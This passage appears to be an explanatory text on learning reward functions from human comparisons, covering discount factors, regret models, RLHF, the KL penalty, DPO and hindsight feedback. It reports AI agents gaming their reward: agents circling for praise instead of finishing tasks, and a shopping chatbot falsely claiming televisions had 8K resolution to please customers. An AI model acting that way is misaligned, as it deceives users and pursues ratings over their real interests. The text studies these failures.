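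Short clips take little time to judge. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people compared clips of one to two seconds in three to five seconds. The researchers collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that asked about whole trajectories, using less than ten times as much human time. They also found clips much more helpful than single states and almost as quick to judge.

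The labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience, so overfitting was a risk. To limit it, the researchers averaged several reward models trained on different resamplings of the judges' answers. They also penalised large network weights, adjusting the penalty to keep the error on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training error. These measures can't detect a wrong assumption about how far ahead the judges were looking.

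### Agents that circle for praise

Some systems learn from ratings that people give while the agent acts, for example by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) noticed that such systems discounted future reward unusually heavily. With programmed rewards, the discount factor γ is rarely below 0.9. With human ratings, most earlier projects used values between 0.7 and 0.9, and Knox and Stone's TAMER system used 0. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only 13% of its weight.

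Low discount factors work because people praise more than they punish. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward, even though some of their agents performed very badly. An agent may then be able to collect positive reward indefinitely by walking in a circle, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit. If the circuit yields an average of 0.5 per step, circling forever is worth 50 at γ = 0.99 but only 1.67 at γ = 0.7. An agent that could finish the task for a reward of 5 would do so at γ = 0.7 but keep circling at γ = 0.99.

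They tested this on mountain car, a task in which a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They trained agents with different discount factors on reward models fitted to 19 trainers' ratings. All 19 agents at γ = 1 and 18 of the 19 at γ = 0.99 ended with the worst possible performance, yet they collected more predicted praise than agents with low discount factors. However, the trainers had rated an agent with γ = 0 and might have rated a more far-sighted one differently.

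A second experiment removed this problem by having each person train an agent that already used the discount factor under test. The 42 participants included in the analysis taught a simulated robot to reach water in a 30-square maze. Success still fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 learned reward functions contained a positive circuit. Most people who trained agents with γ at or above 0.99 adapted by punishing more than they praised, but this often wasn't enough.

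The problem largely disappeared when reaching the water sent the robot back to the start instead of ending the task, because finishing no longer stopped the praise. In this version, with 107 participants, success rates were similar at every discount factor below 1.

Knox and Stone then tested what the successful agents had learned. They blocked the usual route and gave each agent 100 steps to find another. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 agents reached the water, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. The discount factors had looked equally good on the original map, so the advantage of the longer horizon appeared only when the map changed. The groups were small, and agents with different discount factors may have explored different squares, but the gridworld studies of shortened horizons had no test of this kind.

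The advantage may be hard to maintain in larger problems, where an agent can't keep recalculating the value of every state. When Knox and Stone restricted the updates mainly to states near the robot, the robot took a median of 250 steps to first reach the water, instead of 70.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Some participants said that they praised the robot whenever it did what they wanted. Such praise already takes account of where a step leads. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose a similar account of comparisons, in which people prefer the clip with less regret:

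regret(clip) = sum over its steps of [V*(state) − Q*(state, action)]

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(clip 1) − regret(clip 2)))

The regret of a clip is the sum of the value lost at each step by taking the chosen action instead of the best one. If outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, this equals the value of the clip's first state, minus the rewards in the clip, minus the value of its last state. A judge who compares clips by regret therefore considers what could happen after the clip ends.

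Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either clip. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, so the regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

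To compare the models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and the road surface, coins and roadblocks changed the cost of each step. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants.

| Model of the judges | Prediction error (log loss) | Average probability given to the actual answer |
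|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column is a geometric average calculated from the losses. The regret model predicted the answers better, though neither model predicted them well. Part of the remaining error may come from the study design. The regret model assumes that judges can recognise the best action, but the researchers deliberately made it hard to work out.

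The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, learners that assumed regret found near-optimal policies more often than learners that assumed summed reward. With about 180 or more, both always found them. This comparison gave summed reward an advantage, because the researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help that model. Without those data, the summed-reward policies performed worse than random actions.

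Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons are enough to determine which policies are optimal, even if the learner doesn't know the discount factor. Comparisons based on summed reward are not always enough. For example, if every clip lasts one step, the discount factor doesn't affect the answers, so the learner can't infer it.

This guarantee covers only the best behaviour in the environment the judges saw, not the reward itself. Potential-based shaping leaves regret unchanged, so a judge who compares regret can't tell the learner whether dinner is worth 10 or all the value lies in leaving the bakery. Judges who compared summed rewards would reveal this difference. The regret model describes people better, but it also implies that their answers contain less information about what to do in new environments.

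### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If a learner assumes that people judge behaviour by summed reward when they actually judge it by regret, it learns the optimal advantage, Q*(state, action) − V*(state), instead of a reward function. The optimal advantage is the negative of the regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if the learner then plans with this function as if it were a reward.

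If the learner has the exact advantage, the best action in every state of the original environment scores 0 and all others score less. An agent therefore maximises its total score by taking the best action in every state, whatever its discount factor. But adding a constant to every score doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length. The table shows two versions of the scores for the street that fit a regret-based judge's answers about one-step clips equally well.

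| Action | Best action scores 0 | Pastry fixed at its true reward of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk on towards the restaurant | 0 | 7.29 |
| Have dinner | 0 | 7.29 |
| Turn back to the bakery after one step | −1.54 | 5.75 |
| Buy the pastry | −4.29 | 3 |

An agent that uses the scores in the last column with γ = 0 walks to the restaurant and has dinner. With γ = 0.9, walking to the restaurant and having dinner is worth about 25, but pacing back and forth beside the bakery is worth about 66, so the agent never eats. This happens because it counts the future twice, as the assistant waiting at the hut did.

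Knox and colleagues checked this explanation in 1,080 runs across 90 small gridworlds, with simulated judges who followed the regret model. They compared agents that planned with the learned function as a reward against agents that took the highest-scoring action. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, they could predict which agent did better from whether the best loop's total was positive or negative and whether the ideal policy ended the task. Mistaking the learned function for a reward was therefore usually harmless in these gridworlds, and it sometimes helped by cancelling another error.

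They recommend including clips that continue after the task ends, with a reward of zero for every later step. This fixes the constant, and it moved the best score in each state closer to zero. The scores still don't transfer to a new map, because an advantage describes the best action on the old one.

### Scoring a language model's answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same comparison model to chatbots. People, or another language model standing in for them, see a prompt x with two answers and pick one. A reward model, which is a neural network that gives each answer a score r(x, answer), then learns to predict these choices:

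P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, answer 2) − r(x, answer 1)))

Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Each answer counts as a single action, so the clips are one step long. Knox and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's training treated each turn of a conversation separately, which amounts to γ = 0, and that this decision was not explained. They add that it would be justified if people judge an answer by how well it serves the whole conversation, because the scores are then advantages and choosing the answer with the highest immediate score is correct.

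Another reason to be cautious about a higher discount factor is that the reward model's formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding any number c(x) to all the scores for a prompt x therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. Suppose a reward model scores answers to billing questions around 5 and answers to goodbyes around 0. This gap has no effect when γ = 0, but when γ = 0.9 a chatbot could get more total reward by prolonging the discussion of the bill, although nobody expressed a preference for that.

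### The KL penalty

A reward model trained on few comparisons makes mistakes, and a chatbot trained hard against it will find them. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

average score − τ × KL divergence of the new model from the original

The KL divergence grows as the new model's probabilities depart from the original's, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. For each prompt, the best solution is

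new probability ∝ original probability × exp(score / τ)

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior. Suppose the original model gives an honest answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and that after a few unlucky comparisons the reward model scores the flattering answer 2 points higher.

| Penalty strength τ | Probability of the flattering answer |
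|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 5 | 14% |

A strong penalty limits the effect of the error, but the reward model is still wrong. The penalty also helps preserve the original model's faults. If the original model had flattered 90% of the time and the reward model correctly preferred honesty by 2 points, the same penalty of 5 would raise the share of honest answers only from 10% to 14%. Unlike an L1 penalty, which favours small rewards, the KL penalty favours the original model's behaviour.

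Rearranging the solution gives a way of doing IRL on a language model:

score = τ × log(new probability / original probability) + c(x)

Here the new model's answers serve as demonstrations, and c(x) can again be any number for each prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used training method, substitutes this expression into the comparison formula. The unknown c(x) cancels, so the developer can fit the chatbot to people's choices without training a separate reward model.

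Inferring a reward for each token in an answer, the word fragment a model writes at each step, is harder. Without discounting, the probability of an answer depends only on its total reward. The learner can assign that total to the first token, to the last, or to any combination of tokens without changing the predicted behaviour. This is reward shaping within a single answer, so a reward that reproduces a chatbot's style perfectly can still credit the wrong tokens.

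### Ratings before and after the consequences

A single answer's score can include the answer's long-run value only if raters can foresee that value. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that raters often can't, and that a chatbot trained on their ratings learns to make the future look better than it will be. For example, a shopper who is told that a television has the right resolution is pleased immediately, but finds out only later whether it does.

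The proposed remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), shows raters a simulated outcome before they judge. After the chatbot gives advice, a model of the user makes a decision and a model of the world produces the consequences. The advice can affect what the user buys but not how well the product works.

Liang and colleagues tested this mainly in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see each product's price and features, while the customer had to ask. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacked a required feature. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A larger language model simulated the customer, the rater and the world during training, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

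With immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training while their true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together, and in the same example the chatbot said that no television met the requirement.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

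| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have judged the chatbots equally good. For the first chatbot, the immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility, so collecting more of them would not have revealed the problem.

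The effect also extended beyond shopping conversations, the only data used in either training run. On a hallucination benchmark where higher scores mean fewer invented claims, the original model scored 0.44, the model trained on immediate feedback scored 0.43, and the model trained on hindsight feedback scored 0.50.

The human study is good evidence that people judge differently once they know the outcome, but weaker evidence about training on human hindsight, because a language model provided all the training feedback. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulated world do little harm, since the chatbot can't influence them. But a chatbot could still learn to steer customers towards products that the simulator overrates. The shop simulation also involves only one consequence, which is immediate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions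 whose effects unfold over many stages. Advice about a career or an illness would involve such decisions.

### How much behaviour to show

Longer clips show more of an action's consequences, but they make it harder to tell which action caused them. Suppose one action adds 1 to the total reward, and every step adds random variation with a standard deviation of 1. A judge who always picks the clip with the higher total chooses the one containing the better action 69% of the time if the clips last two steps, and 53% of the time if they last 100. Establishing that the action is better takes roughly 50 times as many comparisons with the 100-step clips as with the two-step clips, and each comparison takes longer to watch.

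When people have time for only a few hundred judgements, short clips may be the only practical way to learn anything about individual actions. Collecting more answers reduces the noise, but it does not correct a wrong assumption about what the judges foresee. Short clips therefore work well for judging a robot's gait, where a stumble is visible within a second, but poorly for judging advice that someone will act on next month. If the system being judged can also influence what people expect, as a chatbot can, it seems better to collect fewer judgements and show people the outcome.

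A designer can also reduce the ambiguity by asking a clearer question. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, and that the instructions and interface influence which they judge. A judge comparing the two bakery clips should pick the person with the pastry if asked who has gained more so far, and the one who walked on if asked who made the better choice.
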